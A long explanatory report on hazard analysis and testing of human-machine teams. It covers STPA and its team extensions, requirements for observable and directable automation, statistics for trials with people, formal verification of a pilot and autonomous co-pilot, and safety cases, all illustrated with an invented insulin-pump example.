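Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to make the search for hazards more systematic. The method treats an accident as a failure to control the system and keep it within safe limits, whether or not a part broke.

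An invented example shows its four steps. A patient in intensive care receives insulin from a pump to lower his blood sugar. A dosing adviser reads a glucose sensor and suggests doses to the nurse. Both the nurse and the adviser can pause and restart the pump.

The first step is to name the losses that matter, here the patient's death or injury, and then the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case setting. The pump has two:

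- Insulin flows when the patient's blood sugar is low or will soon become low.
- The patient goes without insulin for too long when he needs it.

The analyst reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that insulin must not flow when the patient's blood sugar is low. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard, as in "pump failure", because this draws the analyst's attention back to broken parts.

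In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what they command, and what information comes back. The nurse and the adviser both command the pump, which acts on the patient. The adviser gets information from the sensor, while the nurse also gets it from the patient, his chart and her colleagues. Each controller bases its actions on a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. The adviser's model contains the patient's blood sugar and how fast it is changing. The nurse's model also includes the fact that a colleague has just disconnected his feeding tube for a scan.

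In the third step, she looks for unsafe control actions. For each command, such as "pause", she considers four possibilities:

- The controller doesn't give the command when the patient needs it.
- The controller gives it when it does harm.
- The command comes too early or too late.
- Its effect stops too soon or lasts too long.

Whether any of these is dangerous depends on the context. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes a table of contexts, with a column for each variable in the process model and a row for each combination of values. If the patient's sugar can be low, normal or high and his feeding can be on or off, the table has six rows. In the row where his sugar is normal and his feeding is off, not pausing the pump is unsafe, because insulin will soon lower his sugar with no food to keep it up. The analyst turns this into a constraint on the controller, which is that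 the adviser must pause the pump when feeding stops.

The fourth step is to explain how the unsafe action could happen. The adviser might keep the insulin running because nobody gave it information about feeding. The analyst also looks for ways a correct command could have no effect, such as a pause that never reaches the pump because the wireless link has dropped. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, describe a drone operator who approves a plan after it has stopped being useful. The fleet's software kept revising the plan, so she was always reviewing a new version.

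### What teams add

Basic STPA examines each controller's actions separately, which isn't enough at the pump. "The nurse doesn't pause when sugar is low" is harmless if the adviser has already paused. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore extend the method to controllers that work together. They start with seven dimensions that describe the structure of a team:

- **Types of controller:** people, machines or both.
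- **Hierarchy:** one supervises the other, they are peers, or the relationship is a mixture.
- **Intent:** cooperative, adversarial or mixed.
- **Connectivity:** each can reach the whole team, only some of it, or nobody.
- **Information exchange:** they send messages, observe each other, or have to predict what the other will do.
- **Roles:** prescribed in advance, changing during the work, or improvised.
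- **Origins:** designers developed them together, or they first meet in the field.

The last dimension is easy to overlook. If the hospital buys the pump from one company and the adviser from another, neither company may have considered what happens when both the pump and the adviser accept a restart command.

The researchers also define nine dynamics, which are patterns of interaction that can go wrong.

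| Dynamic | What it involves | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Keeping compatible beliefs about the situation | Only the nurse knows that feeding has stopped |
| Lateral coordination | Arranging actions directly with each other | The adviser tells the nurse before it pauses |
| Mutually closing control loops | Each supplying part of the control | The adviser calculates a dose and the nurse sets it |
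| Shared authority | More than one controller having the same power | Both can pause |
| Transfer of authority | One handing control to another | The adviser's pause expires as the nurse takes over |
| Dynamic authority | Powers changing during the work | The adviser may restart the pump only at night |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Changes in who supervises whom | In an emergency, the adviser can overrule the nurse |
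| Dynamic membership | Members joining or leaving | Another nurse covers a break |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links appearing or disappearing | The adviser loses the sensor on the way to the scanner |

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature to see whether such patterns occur in practice. The interactions ranged from formation flying and drone light shows to proposed swarms and crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones. All nine dynamics appeared. On average, interactions in systems not yet in service showed more of the dynamics than interactions in systems already in use.

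That difference is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems. The researchers found most of the systems while reading about teaming, and they warn that the sample doesn't represent aerospace systems in general. Proposals also tend to be more ambitious than products, and designers may drop complicated features before the aircraft flies. The review does show that engineers are proposing all nine patterns, which is reason enough to need a way to analyse them.

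### A nurse, an adviser and one pump

The extension, called STPA-Teaming, replaces the single unsafe action with an unsafe combination of actions. If two controllers can each pause or not pause, the analyst checks four combinations, each in two contexts.

| Nurse | Adviser | When the patient's sugar is low | When he needs insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pause | Doesn't pause | Unsafe: insulin keeps flowing | Safe |
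| Pauses | Doesn't pause | Safe while the pause lasts | Unsafe if it lasts too long |
| Doesn't pause | Pauses | Safe while the pause lasts | Unsafe if it lasts too long |
| Pauses | Pauses | Safe while both pauses last | Unsafe if either lasts too long |

When the patient's blood sugar is low, the first row is the main concern. Both controllers have the power to pause, but each may leave the job to the other, so having two may not make the patient twice as safe.

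The table omits time, so the analyst next compares when each pause starts and ends. Taking one event from the nurse and one from the adviser gives four pairs, and each pair can happen in two orders.

| Pair of events | Nurse's event first | Adviser's event first |
|---|---|---|
| Both start a pause | The adviser's command changes nothing | If one button both pauses and restarts, her press restarts the pump |
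| Nurse starts, adviser ends | The pump stays stopped throughout | Insulin flows until she acts |
| Nurse ends, adviser starts | Insulin flows until the adviser acts | The pump stays stopped throughout |
| Both end a pause | She thinks insulin is flowing, but the adviser's pause still holds | The adviser restarts insulin that she had stopped |

The outcomes in the last row depend on how the pump treats two pauses, which the designers may never have decided.

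According to Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, the procedure systematically considers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. All four occur in this case. There is a gap when neither the nurse nor the adviser pauses the insulin, and an overlap when both reach for the same button. The transfer fails if the adviser's pause ends before the nurse's begins. Authority and responsibility are mismatched when the adviser restarts insulin that the nurse is responsible for.

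Take the last case. The nurse pauses the pump because feeding has stopped. The adviser sees normal sugar, has no record of who paused or why, and restarts the insulin. The sensor, the adviser and the nurse have all worked as intended, and the patient's sugar starts to fall. The analyst writes a requirement:

*While a pause set by the nurse is in force, the pump shall not deliver insulin on a command from the adviser.*

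To check that the adviser cannot restart the pump during the nurse's pause, a tester can set the pause, send restart commands from the adviser at low, normal and high blood sugar, and confirm that the pump stays stopped each time.

If the designers protect the adviser's pauses in the same way, though, they create the opposite problem, because the nurse may end her own pause and walk away unaware that the adviser's pause is still stopping the pump. Letting her restart cancel both pauses would avoid this, but she might then restart insulin that the adviser had stopped because the patient's sugar was falling. Either way, someone has to decide who has the final say and what information the pump must give her before she leaves. The standard might also require the pump to warn her at once if it is still stopped after she presses restart, though only a test with nurses would show whether they notice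 the warning.

If each of *n* controllers can take or not take each of *k* actions, there are 2ⁿᵏ combinations. Two controllers with two actions have 16, while three controllers with four actions have 4,096, without counting differences in context or timing. Kopeikin's thesis includes an algorithm that keeps the number manageable by grouping similar cases and automating part of the search. As Neogi and colleagues describe it, the analyst starts with broad combinations, refines those that could be dangerous and discards the rest.

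Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), another MIT thesis, looked for conflicts among three driver-assistance systems and found some that would have stopped the systems from working together on the road. Simonsen and Berby, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used a related extension, STPA-Coordination, on multi-drone missions. They observed people who were unclear about roles, and operators and drones whose intentions didn't match. These studies were trials of the methods, so they show that the methods can find problems but not how many they miss.

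### Authority without responsibility

Even if the new requirement stops the adviser from restarting the insulin, the adviser can still pause it, and the nurse still answers for the patient's treatment. Because of this authority-responsibility mismatch, she also has to monitor the adviser, which takes time and information that may not have been planned for.

Amy Pritchett's research group at Penn State used a computer simulation to study how well such monitoring can work. In the simulation, five small electric drones delivered cookies for a day, flying 30 missions, or 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery. If nobody detected the problem, the drone would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied how authority, responsibility and information were divided among the simulated team members. Wherever one member could act and another was responsible,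 the simulation generated monitoring tasks in basic, full and extended forms.

Neogi and colleagues report that no form of monitoring achieved perfect detection. Accuracy varied significantly with who had which information and when they checked. Monitoring also increased team members' workload and the amount of information they had to exchange. Busy members could put off a check until it was too late to be useful.

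False alarms are part of the difficulty. If the five vehicles share the flights equally, the four sound ones make 48 a day. A check before each flight that wrongly flags 5 per cent of those would give the team two or three false alarms a day, with only one bad battery to find. A stricter threshold for flagging a battery would reduce the false alarms, but the check might then miss the bad one.

The simulated members didn't get bored or come to trust the automation too much, so these limits arose from timing, workload and information alone. Real people would have the same limits and others of their own, but they might also notice things the model left out, such as a burning smell from a battery. The result therefore doesn't provide a detection rate for any real operation, but it undermines the common assumption that a design is safe because someone is responsible for watching it.

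Airline crews partly solve the problem by making monitoring an explicit duty under crew resource management, the discipline of sharing work and information in a cockpit. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new operations may need an equivalent. In a talk covered by Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett criticised the gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation regulations. She argued that designers should explicitly coordinate the roles of people and machines instead of dividing functions between them one by one, though she acknowledged that this is harder.

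If the pump's adviser doesn't need the power to pause, the simplest remedy is to remove that power. If it does, the hospital should give the nurse time to check the pump and staff the ward accordingly.

### Timing and ordinary variation

An analyst can list every combination and still miss a hazard if the timing in the constraints is wrong. Sun and Fleming (2022) developed STPA+ partly for this reason in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*. Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a model of a design meets stated properties, but the proof doesn't rule out dangerous situations that the model omits. STPA+ helps designers find such situations before verification. It covers only hazards that arise without a component failure and leaves failures to other methods.

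Sun and Fleming define three kinds of time window for an action. For a driver joining a motorway, the must-start window is the last stretch in which she can merge before her lane runs out. The must-not-start window covers the times when there is no gap in the traffic. In the remaining time she may merge or wait. If *T* is all the time before the must-start window closes, *M* is the must-start window and *N* is the must-not-start window, the can-start window is

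C = T ∩ ¬(M ∪ N)

With invented figures, the same reasoning gives a deadline for pausing the insulin. The patient's blood sugar is 6.0 millimoles per litre and falls by 1.0 every 20 minutes, and a level below 4.0 is dangerous. Insulin already in his body will keep lowering his sugar at the same rate for 20 minutes after a pause. His sugar would reach 4.0 in 40 minutes, so the pause has to start within 20, when the sensor still reads a normal 5.0. If the adviser waits for a reading of 4.0 before the insulin is paused, his sugar will fall to 3.0. If the adviser relies on a nurse who may take ten minutes to arrive, it has to call her when the reading is 5.5.

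Each limit in STPA+ also comes with the assumptions that make it valid. The 20-minute deadline here depends on the patient's kidneys working normally, because kidney failure makes insulin last longer. If the analyst records that assumption beside the deadline, a hospital can see when the deadline doesn't apply.

The method also lists five ways that a decision can be unsafe without any failure:

- No safe option exists.
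- An option that was safe becomes unsafe because something changed.
- The decision comes too late.
- A delay in the system alters the effect of the decision.
- The calculation is wrong.

The first occurs at the pump if the patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. He may still need insulin as his blood sugar falls, so neither pausing the insulin nor just continuing it is safe. Doctors usually give him glucose along with the insulin. An adviser that can only pause the insulin has no safe option, so its designers need to have it call someone who can treat the patient safely.

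The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed, starts from everyday work instead of commands. The analyst describes each activity, such as taking a blood sample, by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then looks for ways that normal variations in several activities could combine. For example, a sample might reach the laboratory slightly late, the scan might start slightly early, and a porter might disconnect the feeding tube before telling anyone. Each of these is routine, but together they leave the insulin running in a patient who isn't being fed. The method suits wards where people constantly adjust their work, but the analyst has to interview and observe them to learn how they really do it.

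### Whether they find more, and at what cost

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Leveson developed the method and Thomas is one of its leading practitioners. As evidence, they mainly cite presentations at MIT workshops on STPA.

An independent experiment gives evidence against the claim that STPA costs less. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students applied STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure modes and effects analysis. STPA was the most effective but took the most time. The students may have been slow because they were beginners, and the experiment didn't measure the cost of a whole project. STPA could plausibly save more money later in a project, because analysts can start it while the design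 is still a sketch and cheap to change.

The most detailed evaluation comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA. They applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process, and found flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. The organisers compared the results with in-service problems that they had kept from the participants. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current methods.

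The comparison with hidden problems is good evidence because it makes hindsight bias less likely. The opinion about the 737 MAX is weaker evidence, since everyone knew those flights had crashed. Thomas co-wrote the handbook and Van Houdt was one of the FAA's sponsors of the project, so neither was a neutral judge. The findings came from surveys and limited exercises rather than a full certification project. A second team examining a system will also often find something new whatever method it uses. A fairer test would give two equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of hours, but different methods. Judges would then decide which hazards matter without knowing which method had produced each one. The student experiment is closer to this design, though students aren't safety engineers.

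The specialists noted that a company that uses STPA to find new hazards has little reason to show them to a regulator that doesn't require the method, because they could delay certification. The specialists recommended trying STPA in pilot programmes and writing official guidance on it.

### The analyst and the missing numbers

An analyst who draws the nurse, the adviser and the pump but leaves out the feeding tube won't find the hazard of the scan. Sun and Fleming say that STPA relies on the "art of modeling" and gives less help with finding causes than with finding unsafe actions. Software can list every combination in a context table, but only for the variables and controllers that someone has put into the model.

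The method's defenders acknowledge that it takes skill. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs specialists from each relevant field and a qualified facilitator, who usually needs years of experience on large projects. A small hospital would find it hard to assemble such a team. Defenders also point out that every safety analysis depends on competent people. STPA at least requires the analyst to draw the control structure. If the analyst consults the staff, this is a real advantage over a long list of component failures, because a nurse can look at the drawing and ask where the feeding tube is.

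STPA also gives no probabilities, which is a problem for engineers who must show that a plant or an aircraft meets a numerical target. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability makes sense only for events that behave randomly, and that software and people don't. They suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause. But two scenarios that could each kill a patient would then rank equally, even if one were a thousand times more likely, so the ranking wouldn't help a hospital that could afford to fix only one this year.

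The developers are right that a wrong number can mislead, but they go too far in treating people and software as impossible to measure. An adviser that repeats the same error on the same readings still has an error rate on a defined set of patients, and researchers have measured how often people accept wrong advice. The developers are working on the problem, since the *UMich Aero Lecture* lists better risk assessment among its research directions.

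The two approaches can work in sequence. The hospital can use STPA to identify the case where the nurse ends her pause while the adviser's is still in force. It can then set up that situation in a simulated ward and count how many nurses leave the bedside believing the insulin is running.

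## What to require of the machine, and how to test the team

A hospital that counts how many nurses misread a pump still has to decide what the pump should show and how many misreadings are too many. Researchers have been proposing requirements for the machine in a team for more than twenty years. Their lists overlap a good deal but seldom include a pass mark.

### Five requirements on the machine

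Christoffersen and Woods argued in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002) that designers have to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next. Directability means that users can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to intervene.

Two years later, Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, added that the partners should be able to predict each other. People usually agree to work together only tacitly, and they rely on subtle signals to show that they are still taking part. A nurse about to leave a colleague alone with a patient glances at the door or says she is going. Software that stops monitoring the patient gives no such signal unless a designer adds one.

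Coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson published in 2014 with Jonker, van Riemsdijk, Sierhuis and others, derives requirements for observability, predictability and directability from the team's work. As Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman explain in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (2024), the designer lists the capacities that each task needs. She then records who could do the task and whether support from the other team member is necessary, impossible or just helpful. At the insulin pump, one task is to notice that the patient's feeding has stopped. The dosing adviser has no information about feeding, so it needs the nurse to tell it. The designer therefore has to give the nurse a way to do that, such as a button marked "feeding stopped", and show her that the adviser has registered the change.

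In 2018, McDermott and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published a systems engineering guide with a longer list. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) summarises eight factors from it. Besides the three above, the machine should draw the person's attention to critical problems and indicate how likely it is to be right in the current situation. The other factors are adapting to unexpected events, exploring solutions together, and having common ground, meaning shared beliefs, assumptions and intentions.

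*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists fourteen rules of thumb for designers and evaluators. The table matches some of them to five requirements a standard could include.

| Requirement | Example at the insulin pump | Related heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| The user can observe the machine's state and intent | The screen shows who paused the insulin and why | Explain current decisions; make modes clear |
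| She can predict its next action | She can tell when the adviser will restart the insulin | Predictable behaviour |
| She can redirect it | One action overrules the adviser | Defer to people |
| It signals its limits | It warns her when the sensor becomes unreliable | Convey anomalies and misalignment |
| It hands over in time | It calls her while she can still prevent harm | Let people change how involved they are |

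A machine can't fully meet the requirement to signal its limits. It can warn about limits its designers foresaw, such as a sensor reading outside the possible range. But Jalaeian and colleagues point out that automation can't reliably tell when its interpretation of the world is wrong. If mud covers a self-driving car's sensors, the software may interpret a clear road as full of obstacles. They want the display to show the machine's interpretation beside other evidence, so that a person can see the mismatch. The pump could show the sensor's readings beside the nurse's last blood test. A standard needs both an alarm for each known limit and a display that helps people notice the others.

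More warnings aren't always better. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness, from showing data neutrally to taking control. They advise caution because a forceful but misleading interruption can badly impair people's performance. AI Consult's red window, which the officer in Nairobi must acknowledge before continuing, belongs in their most assertive group. Even the green light counts as moderately assertive, because it presents an inference that nothing is wrong.

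The evidence for the heuristics is still thin. The researchers drew them from 120 articles, revised them after eight practitioners tried them on five designs, and revised them again after thirteen more each evaluated two technologies. This process can show whether practitioners understand the heuristics and find them usable, but not whether machines that follow them are safer. The researchers themselves call for empirical tests.

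### From a vague requirement to a pass mark

"The adviser shall hand over to the nurse in good time" sounds reasonable, but two assessors could watch the same handover and disagree about whether it complied. A testable version might read:

*If the adviser receives no valid glucose reading for two minutes, it shall alert the patient's nurse. Within 20 minutes of the last valid reading, she shall have measured his blood sugar herself and decided whether to continue the insulin. The design passes if 60 nurses out of 60 do this in a simulated ward. Each nurse takes part once, has her usual number of patients and doesn't know what will go wrong.*

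Each number needs a reason. The 20-minute limit comes from the hazard analysis, in which a pause had to start within that time to keep the patient's blood sugar out of the dangerous range. The figure of 60 nurses follows from a decision to accept failure in up to 5 per cent of handovers, since 60 successes in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. The two-minute delay is a compromise, because a shorter one would set off alarms whenever the signal dropped briefly and a longer one would use up time the nurse needs.

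An engineer can check the alert on a bench, but has to test the team to check the rest of the requirement. Manufacturers may object that they could fail the test because a hospital has too few nurses. To address this, they could state the tested workload as a condition of use. A hospital that gives its nurses more patients than that would then know that the evidence doesn't cover its wards.

The requirement is still incomplete, because a nurse who stops the insulin at every handover would pass. The tester also has to include patients whose insulin should continue, and to count wrong decisions as failures.

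### Tool or teammate

Many of these proposals describe the machine as a teammate or "team player". This lets designers draw on decades of research on human teams, although Neogi and colleagues warn that the knowledge won't transfer one to one. The comparison has already produced some practical requirements. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues designed an autonomous co-pilot using the airlines' crew resource management. After giving the pilot important information, the co-pilot waits for her to acknowledge it, as a human colleague would. They cite a survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow the same rules.

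Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, prefers powerful tools under human control. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that treating machines as teammates leads designers to imitate people and neglect what computers do differently, and makes it unclear who is responsible. He also argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, for example, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass similarly argued that robots lack qualities that people need in a teammate, such as humanlike mental models.

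Both sides want machines that people can observe, predict and direct, so most of a standard would be the same under either view. They differ on whether the machine should adjust itself to the person. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest that a machine could change the type and frequency of its alerts when it detects that someone is responding more slowly. A standard based on teamwork might require the machine to monitor the person's workload in this way, and require tests of how well it does so. A standard based on treating the machine as a tool would keep the alerts the same until the person changed the settings, and would put more weight on override controls and a record of every action.

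The evidence favours caution about machines that judge their users. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed methods for inferring a person's trustworthiness from her behaviour, and reported that nobody had successfully tested any of them in interaction with people. The ITA framework treats both people and machines as agents with intentions, and includes willingness as well as ability in its assessment of each. Willingness is a sensible thing to assess in a nurse, but an assessor would have no way to test it in a machine such as a pump. The framework's evaluation consisted of interviews and a focus group, with nine participants in total.

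A committee doesn't need to settle this dispute. It can specify how the machine must behave without calling it a teammate, name the person who is responsible for the result, and require evidence from real users before the machine may adapt to them.

### Testing people and machine together

*Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) collected measures for comparing teams at a time when researchers had no agreed set. Some of them help with staffing. Robot attention demand, for example, is the share of task time that a person spends interacting with a robot, and fan-out is the number of similar robots one person can handle at once. Neither measures whether the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. The paper's treatment of "machine self-awareness" is more doubtful. The term refers to how well a machine can detect its own limits,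 but the measures include how long it operates autonomously, so a machine that kept working without detecting its mistake could score well.

In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods proposed two minimum requirements for testing. Testers should measure people and AI together, and should include cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly. In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases using an AI tool that predicted emergencies. With each version of the tool, people did better when the AI was most accurate and worse when it was most misleading, so a test that used only typical cases could have missed the harm.

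To see what each member contributes, the tester gives the same cases to people alone, to the machine alone and to both together. The invented results below are for nurses and a machine that advises on diagnosis.

| | Correct when the adviser is right | Correct when the adviser is wrong | Correct overall if the adviser is wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 85% | 75% | 84.5% |
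| Adviser alone | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Nurse with adviser | 96% | 40% | 93.2% |

The adviser helps the nurse overall, but in the cases where it is wrong, her accuracy falls from 75 per cent without it to 40 per cent with it. The difficulty of the cases can't explain this drop, because she assessed the same cases in both conditions. (In practice, different nurses would do each version, since nobody can assess a case afresh after seeing the answer.) The adviser alone was right slightly more often than the pair, though this count treats all errors as equally serious.

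A simple measure of appropriate reliance is how often people follow right advice minus how often they follow wrong advice. It is 100 points for someone who always distinguishes the two and zero for someone who follows advice at random. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, the difference was only about 13 points. The measure also counts people who reached the same answer as the adviser on their own, even though they didn't rely on it. To account for this, testers can ask a separate group for an answer before showing them the advice and count how many then change it. The group should be separate because committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work.

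The share of wrong advice also affects the result. If half the advice is wrong, participants soon become suspicious. At a realistic rate of 5 per cent, each nurse has to see about twenty cases before the tester learns anything about how she handles an error. One solution is to use many nurses and show each a long run of good advice with a single error near the end. If 12 of 60 nurses accept the error, the estimated acceptance rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 11 to 32 per cent. The errors should come from the machine's records, since a mistake that a tester invents may be easier to spot than one that comes with a language model's fluent explanation.

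Test participants should include new staff, tired staff and people who like the technology, as well as sceptical experts. They should also face their usual interruptions and deadlines, because a test in a quiet room would not show what happens when people are overloaded. Jalaeian and colleagues note that a person overloaded with other tasks will still be held responsible for automated actions she has no chance of controlling.

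Gary Klein, Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and colleagues argued in 2023 that evaluators can demand too much rigour. In their view, testing a prototype shouldn't require a long series of large, complex experiments, and some constraints of laboratory research are inappropriate for this work. This is good advice for testing whether people can learn to use a system and benefit from it, but showing that dangerous failures are rare takes far more trials.

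### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a team fails with probability p each time a certain emergency occurs. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough trials to make this chance no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The tester needs more trials if she wants to allow for some failures.

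| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

She has to choose a column before she starts. If she plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then adds trials until the numbers look acceptable, the result no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

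Three hundred trials also have to be independent. If 30 pilots each do ten, the result depends heavily on which pilots took part. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between results from the same person. With k = 10 and r = 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 107 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 to 2.8 per cent. Repetition also removes the surprise, so a pilot's response to a second engine failure is weak evidence of how she would respond to an unexpected one.

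Testers can run fewer trials with people by measuring the machine and the person separately, provided they measure how the person responds to the machine's errors. Suppose software tests show that an adviser is wrong in at most 1 case in 100, and 60 nurses are each given a wrong answer and all reject it, which implies that nurses accept at most 5 per cent of the adviser's errors. The pair then acts on a wrong answer at most 1 time in 2,000. Showing this directly would take about 6,000 trials with nurses. Either limit could be wrong, so the combined confidence may be as low as 90 per cent. The calculation also leaves out good advice that nurses reject, and it holds only if the errors in the test are as hard to spot as those the adviser will make in service.

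Simulators make such numbers easier to reach. Engineers can run software through millions of simulated cases overnight, and a flight simulator can reproduce an emergency that would be too dangerous to stage in the air. But pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong and know that nobody will die, so they may react faster than they would on an ordinary flight. Testers can reduce this effect by introducing the emergency without warning during a routine training session, and can later compare the results with incident reports.

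Simulated people add less. If a programmer assumes that nurses accept 20 per cent of wrong advice, ten million runs will give a very precise result for nurses who behave that way, but they won't show whether real nurses do. Such models can still reveal problems of timing and workload, as Penn State's drone simulation did. They can also show which assumptions about people affect the result most, and so which to test first.

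### Proving properties of a pilot and co-pilot

Integration testing can realistically cover only a small share of a complex system's behaviour, according to *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024). Formal verification instead covers every situation a model allows. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, from Collins Aerospace and two universities, applied it to a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot in a simulated tiltrotor aircraft.

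In one of their scenarios, tall buildings interfere with GPS. The co-pilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser scanner and a motion sensor, tells the pilot that GPS seems unreliable, and recommends another sensor. The pilot can agree or disagree. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the co-pilot finds alternative sites for the pilot to choose from.

The researchers wrote a contract for each member of the team, listing what that member could assume about its inputs and what it guaranteed. One of the pilot's guarantees was that she responds whenever the co-pilot reports an unreliable sensor. A software tool then checked whether the contracts together implied nine properties of the team. One was that the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. Finally, they translated the co-pilot's program into the language of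 a second tool and checked its requirements there.

This work partly answers CRUSER's complaint that no method links the safety of the whole system to requirements that engineers can verify, though only for two scenarios. Some requirements had only approximate equivalents in the co-pilot's program, because the researchers had built it in parallel with the team model and it did not represent the concept of a recommended sensor.

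The process uncovered nine errors. Five were in the co-pilot's design, one in its requirements, two in the translation and one in the pilot's contract. The co-pilot could, for example, recommend switching sensors without checking that the new one was reliable. An incorrectly declared variable had also made the tool prove properties that it should have rejected.

They later let the co-pilot learn how large a position error had to be before the pilot wanted a warning. Davis, who led the project, reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team proved each requirement again after adding the learning function. They trained the co-pilot with a scripted pilot. According to Neogi and colleagues, the learned preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials. But the final values depended on the starting values, and they found deciding when to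 stop training "more an art than a science".

Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, extended the learning to all three sensors and put limits on it. The co-pilot never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about dangerous ones, so it learns only what to do about two levels in between. This restriction is sensible because bad training can't turn off the most important warnings. But the team model doesn't represent how feedback changes the threshold, so the proofs hold wherever the threshold settles and can't show that it settles at a good level.

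In training, the co-pilot gains a point when its decision matches the pilot's preference and loses one when it doesn't, so a pilot who habitually dismisses useful warnings would train it to stop giving them. The experiment couldn't reveal this risk because the scripted pilot's preferences were fixed.

Ganeriwala and colleagues also examined what happens if the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, and two of the team's requirements failed. One requires her to respond, and the other limits when the aircraft may keep using an unreliable sensor. The tool produced a two-step example in which the system kept using the bad sensor, even though a reliable one was available, because the pilot had neither agreed nor disagreed. In the simulated aircraft, the co-pilot can now switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds and the error is within a set threshold. This fixes the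 problem but takes the decision away from a pilot who needs more time. One of Boeing's test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser.

Even when the pilot always responds, the proofs don't show that she responds well. Her contract requires an answer, and "agree" is always an acceptable one. A pilot who agreed with every warning without reading it would satisfy the contract, and all nine properties of the team would still hold.

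The pilot's agreement with the co-pilot could even make matters worse. The co-pilot treats a sensor as reliable if its position is close to that of at least one other sensor. If two sensors share an error, the co-pilot will report that the third, correct one is unreliable. A pilot who agrees will then switch to a wrong position, even though the team has met every requirement the researchers proved.

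Writing a contract for the pilot is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions about her explicit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest checking these assumptions with real pilots in a simulator and using the interface to enforce some of them. For example, the display could disable the abort-landing button except during a landing, which would remove one possible error without any trials. No interface can make a pilot answer a sensor warning within five seconds, or answer it correctly, so those assumptions still need trials with real pilots.

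## Safety cases from the trained model to the working team

Someone has to explain why hazard lists, trials with nurses and proofs about a co-pilot's program justify the conclusion that a team is safe enough to start work, and the usual way to do this is a safety case. It has four parts. In the insulin pump example, the claim might be that the dosing adviser can't restart the insulin while a nurse's pause is in force. The evidence is a bench test in which the pump ignored 500 restart commands. The argument explains why the test is enough, for example because the adviser has only one connection to the pump and the test used it. The context is the pump, software version and ward the claim is meant to cover. Without the argument, a reader might not realise that a second connection, say through the hospital's wireless network, would mean the test wasn't enough.

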